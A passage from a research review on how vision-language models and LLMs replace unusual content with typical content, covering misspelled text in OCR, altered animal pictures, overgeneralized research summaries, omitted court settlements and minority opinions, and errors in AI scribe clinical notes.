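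Cheng and colleagues asked 15 models to return only the text inside a red rectangle. Every model sometimes gave the ordinary word instead of the text shown, from 8.45% of images for Gemini 3.1 Flash to 58.51% for InternVL3-38B, with an average of about 26%. These rates don't apply to everyday signs, because they designed the images to provoke the error.

They then gave four of the models the same text without its surroundings. In one version they painted everything outside the rectangle grey, and in another they cropped the image to the text. The table shows how often each model still gave the ordinary word.

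| Model | Full image | Surroundings grey | Crop only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44% | 24% | 8% |

The models also copied more of the text exactly. Qwen's share of exact copies rose from 47.5% to 68% when the surroundings were greyed out, and to 87% when the image was cropped. Greying the surroundings doesn't change the text's pixels, so the full image already contained the evidence the model needed. Cropping can also enlarge the text, which may explain part of its larger effect.

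Painting the surroundings grey removes clutter as well as meaning, so in a separate test Cheng and colleagues placed each of 150 patches of text, unchanged, in two scenes. Eleven models gave the ordinary word in 11.2% of cases when the scene suggested it and in 6.9% when the scene made the text look like an identifier to be copied exactly. But two Qwen models made the error more often against plain grey than in either scene, so a suggestive scene isn't the only trigger.

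### Which misspellings the models corrected

To estimate how strongly language alone favours the ordinary spelling, Cheng and colleagues used DistilGPT2, a small language model that never saw the images. They calculated

D = ℓ(c) − ℓ(y)

where c is the ordinary word, y is the printed one and ℓ is the average log-probability of a word after four neutral openings. They divided the images into five groups by D. The 15 models gave the ordinary word for 20.47% of images in the group where DistilGPT2 favoured it least and 38.03% in the group where it favoured it most. How likely the ordinary word was by itself had no clear effect once they accounted for D. This fits Bayes' rule, in which the outcome depends on how much more likely one candidate is than the other.

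The models also corrected misspellings of longer words more often, at a rate of 14% when the ordinary word had four or five characters and 45% when it had at least ten. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a small Qwen model, which restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. The kind of alteration probably explains the difference. Lee and colleagues shuffled all the letters between the first and the last, which makes a long word hard to recognize, while a long word with one wrong letter still looks much like the original.

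Cheng and colleagues caution that the patterns for word preference and length are exploratory associations and don't establish causes. DistilGPT2's preferences may also differ from those of the models they tested. Some apparent corrections could be ordinary misreadings. When the misspelling swapped a lowercase "l" and "i", the models gave the ordinary word 60% of the time, compared with 37% for other pairs of similar letters.

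### Altered words on a clean page

Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems, including two conventional OCR programs, on whole pages of sharp, computer-generated print in which they had altered about 5% of the characters. On English pages with scrambled words, the conventional programs made errors but never restored an original word. For the VLMs, restored words made up between 0% and 59% of the errors on scrambled words. Because errors were infrequent, every model restored less than 5% of all scrambled words.

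Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words on these pages, but it corrected 11% of the misspelled signs. So a model that copies text faithfully from documents can still change it when copying from a photograph.

The alterations also increased errors on the words around them. For one Qwen model, the error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.4% on normal pages to 2.9% on pages with scrambled words. The error rates of the two conventional programs rose much less.

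To see where the rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and measured signals inside the same Qwen model. In some layers, the model gave about twice as much attention to the image of a scrambled word as to the original, so it wasn't just skipping that part of the page. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where its internal signals differed least from those for the original word. When random letters replaced the whole word, the result resembled no real word, and the model never restored the original.

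### Silent modernization of old documents

Old documents contain many spellings that are now rare but were correct at the time. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues compared a Qwen VLM with TrOCR, a network built specifically for text recognition, on about 10,000 lines of English print, mostly from the eighteenth century. They had trained both on similar historical material. The table gives examples of each system's errors.

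| System | Printed text | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Antient history | Ancient history |
| Qwen | imploy their thoughts | employ their thoughts |
| Qwen | rigorously enforced | merely enforced |
| Qwen | Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains |
| TrOCR | Celtæ | Celteze |
| TrOCR | lords of, see Lords | jects of, see hards |

A historian studying how spelling changed would lose the evidence in the first two rows, and the errors in the next two change the meaning. All four transcripts consist of real words, so a spelling checker wouldn't flag them. TrOCR's errors were more often visible nonsense, but it also changed "inequality" to "incapable", and a substantial share of both systems' errors were real words.

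Qwen still got fewer characters wrong overall, 0.60% compared with 1.05% for TrOCR. Vesalainen and colleagues conclude that the lower error rate may outweigh the risk of modernization, even for demanding editorial work, if editors know to watch for it.

The consequences are more serious in an archive of state violence. For *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested OCR systems on 175 pages from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best vision-language model (VLM) had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best conventional program. But some VLMs replaced the names of people or countries with different ones, usually where the original was clearly legible. Some also added names to lists. The systems that accepted written instructions had been told to preserve the spelling and not to invent text.

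Such changes barely affect CER. If a model writes "López" instead of "Pérez" on a page of 3,000 characters, three characters are wrong and CER rises by 0.1 percentage points. A conventional program that misreads three letters in three different words gets the same score, but a reader could probably correct those errors. Gardella and colleagues describe examples but don't count them, so the study doesn't show how common the substitutions are. They suggest scoring names, dates and other key facts separately.

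Comparing several models doesn't reliably expose the errors either. In the test with misspelled signs, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 images, and 18 were wrong. In 16 of the 18, all three gave the ordinary word. Requiring a fourth model to agree excluded 165 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. But different VLMs invented different words for an unreadable part of one Uruguayan page. Disagreement can therefore reveal a guess about missing text, but models biased toward the same ordinary word can all replace an unusual spelling with it.

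### Five-legged dogs and three-legged birds

The same thing happens with objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals and kept only the pictures where the extra leg was clear. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had, and the models were right 2.12% of the time. The researchers also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Across all seven kinds of image, accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched what prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects.

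Newer models do better on a different set of images but fall well short of people. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one normal picture and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with the models' extended reasoning turned off.

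| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25 answers) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. The two studies used different pictures and question formats, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress.

When the models answered incorrectly about altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Random errors would have done so about a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. The models gave the usual number more often when a part, such as a leg, was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22–36%).

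*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on normal pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts mentioned what is usually true before asking the question, which made the test harder.

### Clear evidence and blurred evidence

The pictures in these tests still contained the information the models needed, unlike a blurred image. People saw the altered parts, and models could read many of the misspelled words once the scene was removed. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The encoders had therefore captured the extra leg, and the language model overrode that evidence when it produced the answer.

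The two failures can still combine. When Cheng and colleagues moderately blurred the misspelled text, the average correction rate rose from 26% to 37%. The researchers didn't check whether the blurred text was still readable, so some of these corrections may have been reasonable guesses. Poor counting also contributes to the errors on altered pictures. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on these pictures was 69% when the correct count was two and 20% when it was seven or more.

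### Prompts and designs that help

Telling a model not to correct anything helps somewhat. In two Qwen models, this instruction reduced the extra errors caused by Lee and colleagues' altered pages by roughly 30–50%, but slightly increased errors on normal pages. The Uruguayan test shows that models may still make corrections despite such an instruction. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that counts might be unrealistic, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 percentage points. People scored about the same with and without the warning.

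Removing the context helped more in some tests. Vo and colleagues raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing the background. In *CounterCount*, blurring everything except the parts to be counted added only 4.3 points, perhaps because a leg or a feather is enough to identify the animal. Sun and colleagues found that crops and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but made little difference to several open-weight models or even hurt them. In *Reading or Guessing?*, which tested VLMs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found that changes that helped in one language often hurt in the other.

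Longer reasoning has mixed effects. It raised accuracy by 3.8 points for four models in *CounterCount*. But the reasoning version of one Qwen model corrected 38% of the misspelled signs, compared with 19% for the ordinary version. In one case, the reasoning version wrote down the printed word "uher", flagged it as doubtful and answered "usher".

Training can shift the balance more directly. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, which raised the share of clear text it copied exactly from 66% to 83%. But the benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training two small models to count legs on simple drawings raised their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals from 0% to 22–35%, but helped much less with other objects.

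### When correction is the task

Some users want corrections. Many libraries, for example, have poor transcripts of old scans and can't afford to process the pages again. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, had language models correct such transcripts without the page images. GPT-4o reduced the character error rate of eighteenth-century English texts by 58.1%.

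That figure treats the long s (ſ), then used by printers, as the same letter as a modern s. If replacing it counts as an error, the reduction is only 34.9%. For Finnish newspapers, an improvement of 11.9% becomes a deterioration of 10.1% if swapping "w" and "v" counts as an error. Even when these swaps aren't counted, all six open-weight models made the Finnish transcripts less accurate.

Modern spelling makes a text easier to search, since a reader looking for "ancient" would otherwise miss "Antient". But someone quoting the book or studying its language needs the original spelling. An archive can serve both readers by storing the modernized text alongside a literal transcript and the page image.

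## Summaries of papers, court records and public opinions

A summary, unlike a transcript, has to leave out most of its source, so losing a rare detail is a failure only if the reader needed it. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program for checking summaries of hospital records that assesses separately whether each source sentence belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it.

A missing detail is, by itself, weak evidence that a model is biased towards typical content. Better evidence would come from comparing models with people who summarized the same text, or from comparing details that matter equally but differ in how common they are. Even then, rare details tend to differ from common ones in other ways, since they may appear only once, late in a long document, or in pieces that the reader has to put together. A model without this bias could miss them for any of these reasons.

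### How a narrow finding becomes a general one

One clinical trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as dulaglutide being an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the weekly dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety, which the trial's conclusion didn't mention.

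The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who looked for three changes that widen a claim:

- **From a specific group to a whole category.** "Patients in this sample benefited" becomes "patients benefit". Linguists call the second kind of statement a generic. It doesn't specify whether it means some patients, most or all.
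- **From past to present tense.** "The drug reduced pain" describes what happened in one study, while "the drug reduces pain" also covers people who take it now.
- **From description to recommendation.** A report that a treatment worked becomes advice to use it.

Each change removes only a word or two, and the result may still be true, but the reader can no longer tell how much the evidence supports.

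Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles that experts had also summarized in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 83% of the models' would have. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening an article doesn't force a writer to widen its claims.

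The results varied greatly between models. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. The last column shows results for a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized, plain request | Generalized, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
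| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models generalize more, and across all the abstracts it roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts, but this doesn't rule one out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as often as the abstracts did.

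The length of the source and the position of its limits explain little of this, because abstracts are short and, in the examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print, the limits are usually in the same sentence that the model rewrote. Random choice of words may explain some of it, since the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. As with a clearly pronounced rare word, the source states the qualifier, so the faithful wording may already be the likeliest. That would explain why the lower temperature, which favours likelier words, went with fewer generalized conclusions rather than more.

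Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training contributes to overgeneralization, because raters may reward confident answers that seem to apply to everyone. This would resemble the typicality bias described earlier, but they didn't test it. Models may also have learned to overgeneralize from scientific papers, which often do the same.

The study counted changes in wording, not false claims. A summary counted as generalized if it changed "was associated" to "is associated" or added a treatment recommendation. The milder changes were much more common. Given the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic claim in 51 of 200 summaries and a recommendation in 5. The human comparison is also demanding, because *Journal Watch* authors are experts writing for other experts, and nobody had told the models to write for such readers. A university press office might generalize as often as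 the models did.

### Tests of newer models

More recent studies suggest the problem hasn't disappeared, but they test it less directly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions on five-point scales. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions as applying less broadly than laypeople did, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher.

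They also asked people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified generalization "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people preferred to begin with "This study suggests", and so did DeepSeek. These are preferences about wording, so they don't show how often either model drops a qualifier when it summarizes a paper.

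In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who didn't know which summaries were human scored the human ones higher for information and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5. They rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, so lack of space doesn't explain the models' lower scores for information and faithfulness.

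Readers can therefore miss lost content when the writing is smooth, particularly if they give only one overall verdict. But Liu and colleagues didn't separate rare from common information, so their results don't show which details the models lost.

Qualifiers also appear to be getting rarer in papers themselves. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. Models may have removed cautious wording, but researchers' own habits may also have changed.

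### Age groups in medical reviews

Patients' age is a useful test because it matters whichever group a study covers. A dose that is safe for adults may harm a child. If models replace unusual patients with typical ones, they should omit references to children and older people more often than references to adults.

In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep descriptions of age when they summarize research. They used 44 systematic reviews, which combine the findings of many studies. Each review covered only children, only adults or only older adults. Three models received the abstracts of the studies in a review and wrote an abstract for the whole review. The table shows how many of the age descriptions in the published review also appeared in the model's version.

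| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

All three models lost the most information about adults, whereas a simple bias towards typical patients would produce the opposite. This may be because medical writers often treat adults as the default and don't mention their age, and models may have learned to do the same. A reader would probably guess "adults" correctly, so leaving it out may do less harm than leaving out "children".

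Mentioning the age group in the prompt didn't reliably help. For the adult reviews, it raised Qwen's share from 78% to 93% but also led the model to invent more groups, while GPT-4.1 Nano's share fell from 81% to 62%. The invented groups included prisoners, who appeared in a summary about helping young adults stop smoking.

The models are small or old, and 14 or 15 reviews per age group is a small sample. The statistical tests compared models within each age group, not one age group with another. The study shows that models can lose important details about patients, but it does not support the idea that they omit the rarest patients first.

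### Settlements missing from court summaries

Court records are a harder test because they can be hundreds of times as long as an abstract. In *GAVEL* (2026), Dou, Mamut and Xu had 12 models summarize 100 American civil rights cases, ranging in length from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts had already summarized these cases for a public website, spending one to four hours on each.

Dou and colleagues compared the two summaries using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the judge and the terms of any settlement. Another language model extracted these items from both summaries and scored how well they matched. For an item with a single value, the score was 1 if the two values were the same, 0.5 if one contained the other and 0 otherwise. For an item with several values, the score accounted for both missing and extra values.

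The models' errors were mostly omissions rather than inventions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the checklist information that the experts' summaries contained, and 66.6% of what it included matched. The prompt defined every checklist item, so the models are unlikely to have left things out because they misunderstood what the summary was for.

The five best models scored above 0.6 on basic facts about the case, its legal basis and the judge. They scored below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and monitoring (checks on whether the parties comply). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on the filing date and between 0 and 0.12 on the three kinds of settlement information.

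Settlement terms appeared in 8 of the 100 cases and monitoring in 15, because many of the lawsuits were recent and still under way. As with the lesions, a model that never mentioned settlement terms would still be right about them in the other 92 cases.

But settlements differ from filing dates in more than rarity. Dou and colleagues note that settlements usually come near the end of a record, while the names of the parties recur throughout. Settlements also tend to have several terms, and all the models did worse on items with several values. With only eight cases, a few difficult settlements could also change the score considerably.

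When a case was too long for a model, Dou and colleagues cut text from the end of each document, which could have removed a settlement. These cuts can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, because its million-token limit left room for every case. Its checklist score fell by about 10% between the shortest and longest cases, so length had an effect, but the drop was much smaller than the gap in results between filing dates and settlements.

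### Reading the record in pieces

To find out whether the missing items could be recovered, Dou and colleagues split each record into 16,000-token pieces. A model read the pieces in order and kept a running list for each checklist item, which it either added to or left unchanged after each piece. The table shows how much more of the experts' information these lists contained than the summaries by the five best models, in percentage points.

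| Information | Match score of the five best models' summaries | Gain from reading in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | above 0.6 | 13.9 points |
| Judge | above 0.6 | 20.1 points |
| Legal basis | above 0.6 | 25.3 points |
| Court decrees | about 0.4–0.5 | 30.4 points |
| Factual background | about 0.4–0.5 | 34.6 points |
| Monitoring | below 0.2 | 20.9 points |
| Settlements | below 0.2 | 36.6 points |
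| Related cases | below 0.2 | 45.9 points |

Dou and colleagues achieved an average gain of 28.2 points over all nine groups of items, a relative improvement of 60%, with open-weight models that had written worse summaries than the top five. Much of the missing information was therefore in the record, in a form that even a weaker model could use.

Reading in pieces changes several things at once, though. The model attends to every passage, wherever it is in the record, and looks for one item at a time. A list can also be as long as necessary, while a summary has to be selective, so some of the gain may come from having more room. In the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, and most of the commercial models wrote only 500 to 800.

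The lists also contained more errors. Models tended to keep wrong values once they had added them, and they filled in items that should have stayed empty. On a score that penalizes both missing and extra information, the best of these models reached 38.8. GPT-4.1 reached 46.9 by reading the whole record at once and answering a separate question about each item.

Related cases and settlements gained the most, which suggests that the original summaries had neglected them in particular. But monitoring, which is also rare, gained less than the legal basis did. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers could move a settlement to the start of the record, or mention it as often as the parties' names, and see whether the models still left it out.

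### Minority opinions among a thousand

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments, according to Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*. An official who reads only an AI summary of the comments can't tell whose arguments it left out.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries cover unusual opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. They had 18 models summarize the opinions and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

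The researchers defined a minority opinion in two ways. First, they asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted everyone who said yes. Second, they used a program that converts each opinion into numbers representing its meaning. They grouped opinions on tariffs by whether they were positive, negative or neutral, and opinions on AI by topic, then picked out the opinions in each group that were most isolated from their neighbours.

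| Question | Gap, people who felt in the minority | Average gap, isolated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| AI in daily life | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

The summaries represented minority opinions less well under both definitions. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The minority gap is consistent but modest. One point on the human raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 here, so even the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point.

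The groups identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in the minority gave common answers, such as not being sure what tariffs would do. Many of those with isolated opinions didn't consider themselves unusual. One wrote about using AI to ferment kombucha, and another thought tariffs would restart conversations about race.

Neither definition identifies the people on the less popular side of an issue, so the results don't show how often summaries omit that side. The researchers looked for isolated opinions separately among positive and negative answers. A supporter of a popular policy could therefore count as a minority for giving an unusual reason, while an opponent who gave the usual reasons would not.

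The scoring could also have produced part of the gap. Human raters had judged too few summaries to cover every combination, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate their ratings. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, which was better than the large language models they tried but far from perfect. The model may give a summary a lower score for covering an opinion if that opinion is vague or strangely worded. The random groups don't rule this out, because they contain few such opinions.

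Repetition is even harder to separate from bias. An isolated opinion is one that hardly anyone else expressed, and a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to concentrate on points that many people made. The study didn't include human summaries of the same opinions, so it can't show whether a person would have covered the rare ones better.

### Speaking in the middle of a debate

The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference in that study, but it does in others. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), Cunningham, Cross and Greene had five models summarize European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They were also less faithful to speakers who didn't use English, and they represented left-of-centre parties better than others.

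A politician who speaks in the middle may have an ordinary opinion, so this loss of content is unrelated to how typical the content is. A study that didn't record speaking order could mistake it for a bias against whichever party usually speaks in the middle.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Cunningham and colleagues then had the models summarize each speech separately, under headings such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and combine the results. This greatly reduced the effect of speaking order, but the differences between parties and languages remained. As with the court records, working in pieces helps with details that a model misses because of where they appear in the text.

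Position seems to matter less in short texts. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how four older models summarized product reviews and news interviews. About 6% of the summaries were clearly closer in meaning to the beginning of the text than to the middle.

A change of tone was more common, affecting about 22% of summaries. In the product reviews, most changes were towards neutral, which made enthusiastic or angry customers seem more moderate. In the interviews, 11–16% of summaries turned neutral, depending on the model, but another 7–9% turned negative, mostly from neutral.

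### Equal or proportional coverage

Whether a summary treats a minority fairly depends on how much space the minority should get. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes two standards: equal representation, in which every group gets the same share of the summary, and proportional representation, in which the shares match those in the source. Posterior sampling met the proportional standard for faces. The 2018 paper doesn't favour either standard, and *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) lets users set any other shares they consider ideal.

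Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that proportional shares work badly when people repeat one another. Suppose a hotel has 12 reviews. Eight are positive, with four praising the view and four the breakfast. The other four are complaints, one each about noise, damp, the lift and a wrong bill.

A proportional summary has to be two-thirds positive. One sentence each about the view, the breakfast and the noise would meet that ratio but leave out three of the four complaints. Including all four complaints would require eight positive sentences, but there are only two positive things to say.

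Li and colleagues propose a standard called equal coverage, which looks at the reviews instead of the sentences. A randomly chosen review from any group should be equally likely to support a randomly chosen sentence of the summary. For K groups, they measure the unfairness as

EC = (1/K) · Σ |p − p_k|

where p_k is this probability for group k and p is the probability for all reviews together. In the three-sentence summary, every positive review supports one sentence in three, so its group has a probability of 1/3. Only one of the four complaints supports any sentence, which gives 1/12 for that group. The probability for all 12 reviews is 1/4, and EC is 0.125. A summary with one sentence for each of the six points has an EC of 0, because every review supports exactly one sentence in six.

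That summary covers everything but could still mislead, because two-thirds of its sentences are complaints although two-thirds of the guests were happy. Words such as "most" and "one guest" can correct this by showing how many people made each point. A summary that drops these words loses information even if it keeps every point, as a medical summary does when it shortens "patients in this sample" to "patients".

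A single summary may be unbalanced by chance, so Li and colleagues also check whether a model is unbalanced in the same way across many summaries. They tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news, and most tended to over-represent particular groups. Many newer models have been released since, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

Neither standard fully solves the problem of the thousand opinions, because both require someone to define the groups first, and a person with a unique argument doesn't belong to one. Equal coverage also requires only that a summary too short to include every opinion omit each group's opinions at the same rate, so any particular point can still be left out.

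For some purposes, how many people make a point is a poor guide to its importance. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them copies from organized campaigns. A summary that gave each point space in proportion to the number of comments making it would consist largely of the campaigns' templates. Spangher and colleagues found that roughly 30% of commenters on federal rules have specialized knowledge, and that agencies sometimes adopt their wording. Courts also expect agencies to respond to significant comments, even those made by only one person.

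## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe transcribes a medical appointment and then summarizes it, so it can lose a rare detail at either step. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the study that includes the telephone call and moisturizer examples described earlier. They found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes. Some of these errors made the note more typical than the consultation, but many did not.

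### From a conversation to a note

These products are also called ambient scribes because they listen in the background while the clinician and patient talk. A speech recognizer turns the audio into a transcript and sometimes gets rare words wrong. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, which the clinician should check before signing.

Most notes follow a template. A common one, SOAP, has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), examination findings and test results (objective), the clinician's assessment, and the plan. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts used to have GPT-4 write such notes. The template in the prompts has a line for the physical examination, and one instruction is to always document whether the patient has drug allergies. If nobody mentioned allergies,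 "no known allergies" would fit the heading and look normal, but it would be made up. The prompts therefore also allow the model to write that something was not mentioned.

An AI scribe can also replace an unusual entry with a common one. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that used both video and audio recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". This was one of 46 errors in 2,160 entries. Many of the others, such as nine wrong dates of birth, have no obvious connection to how common an entry is.

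### How Fox and colleagues counted errors

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes. The researchers then looked for errors in four steps:

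1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model rated how important each one was, and the researchers kept 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these with the full transcript. Their instruction was to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to do so.
4. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

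This left 618 findings in 177 notes. Because several searches could find the same error, the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 separate errors.

Errors appeared in 21% of Scribe A's notes, 40% of Scribe B's and 42% of Scribe C's. These rates can't be compared fairly because Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two worked from audio. None of the products had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

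Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing what the models had decided. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But they also accepted all 13 of the suspected errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when asked whether a suspected error is real. The study comes from Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so has a commercial interest in having scribes checked.

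### An examination by telephone

In 10 consultations, the transcript shows that no physical examination took place, but Scribe B or C documented one anyway. Some of the content came from what patients said. In the telephone call described earlier, for example, the note describes the patient's rash in an examination section. A later reader would trust such a description more because a clinician appears to have observed it. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they can't say how often this happens.

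Bayes' rule shows how a template could lead to this error. Suppose 95% of notes with an examination heading have findings under it. Clinicians don't always describe an examination aloud, so a transcript that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that none took place. If a transcript is four times as likely to lack any mention of an examination when none took place as when one did, the probability that there was no examination rises from 5% to 17%. A model that chose the most probable answer would still record an examination.

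The telephone call contained much stronger evidence, because the clinician said an examination was impossible. If a clinician is 1,000 times as likely to say this when there was no examination as when there was one, the probability that there was none is 98%.

### A splint that the clinician cancelled

In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A recorded the spica as applied, and Scribe B made the same kind of error.

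This error didn't fit any category in the published lists of scribe errors that Fox and colleagues used. The scribes hadn't invented the splint, since the clinician mentioned it. The error could be a regression toward typical content, because clinicians seldom name a treatment and then cancel it in the next sentence. It may also be that the scribes handled the correction badly, whatever the treatment. Researchers could test these explanations by swapping the two treatments in the script, or by having the clinician cancel treatments ranging from very common to very rare. All the examples come from one consultation, so nobody knows how common the problem is.

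### Which errors make a note more typical

Fox and colleagues sorted most of their findings into 17 groups. The table lists ten of these groups, with a judgement on whether each type of error makes the note more typical than the consultation.

| Error | Findings | Consultations | More typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | Yes |
| Swelling or redness recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | Yes |
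| Urgent warning signs turned into routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Probably |
| Advice or negative answers that never came up | 20 | 8 | Probably |
| Treatment options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | Probably |
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Sometimes |
| Invented names and sex | 93 | 34 | Sometimes |
| Cancelled splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | Unclear |
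| Spoken diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | No |

The groups marked "yes" or "probably" contain 134 of the 618 findings, or about a fifth. The closest parallel to a missing lesion is an error in the note for a patient with inflamed knees. The examination found swelling and redness, but the note lists both as absent.

Medication errors can make a note either more or less typical. Replacing Cetraben with cetirizine probably made that note more typical. But when another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. This error made the note less typical, because ibuprofen is the more usual drug for cramps.

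The scribes also filled in details about patients' identities that they should have left blank, but not always with typical ones. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another note described a patient called John Smith as a woman.

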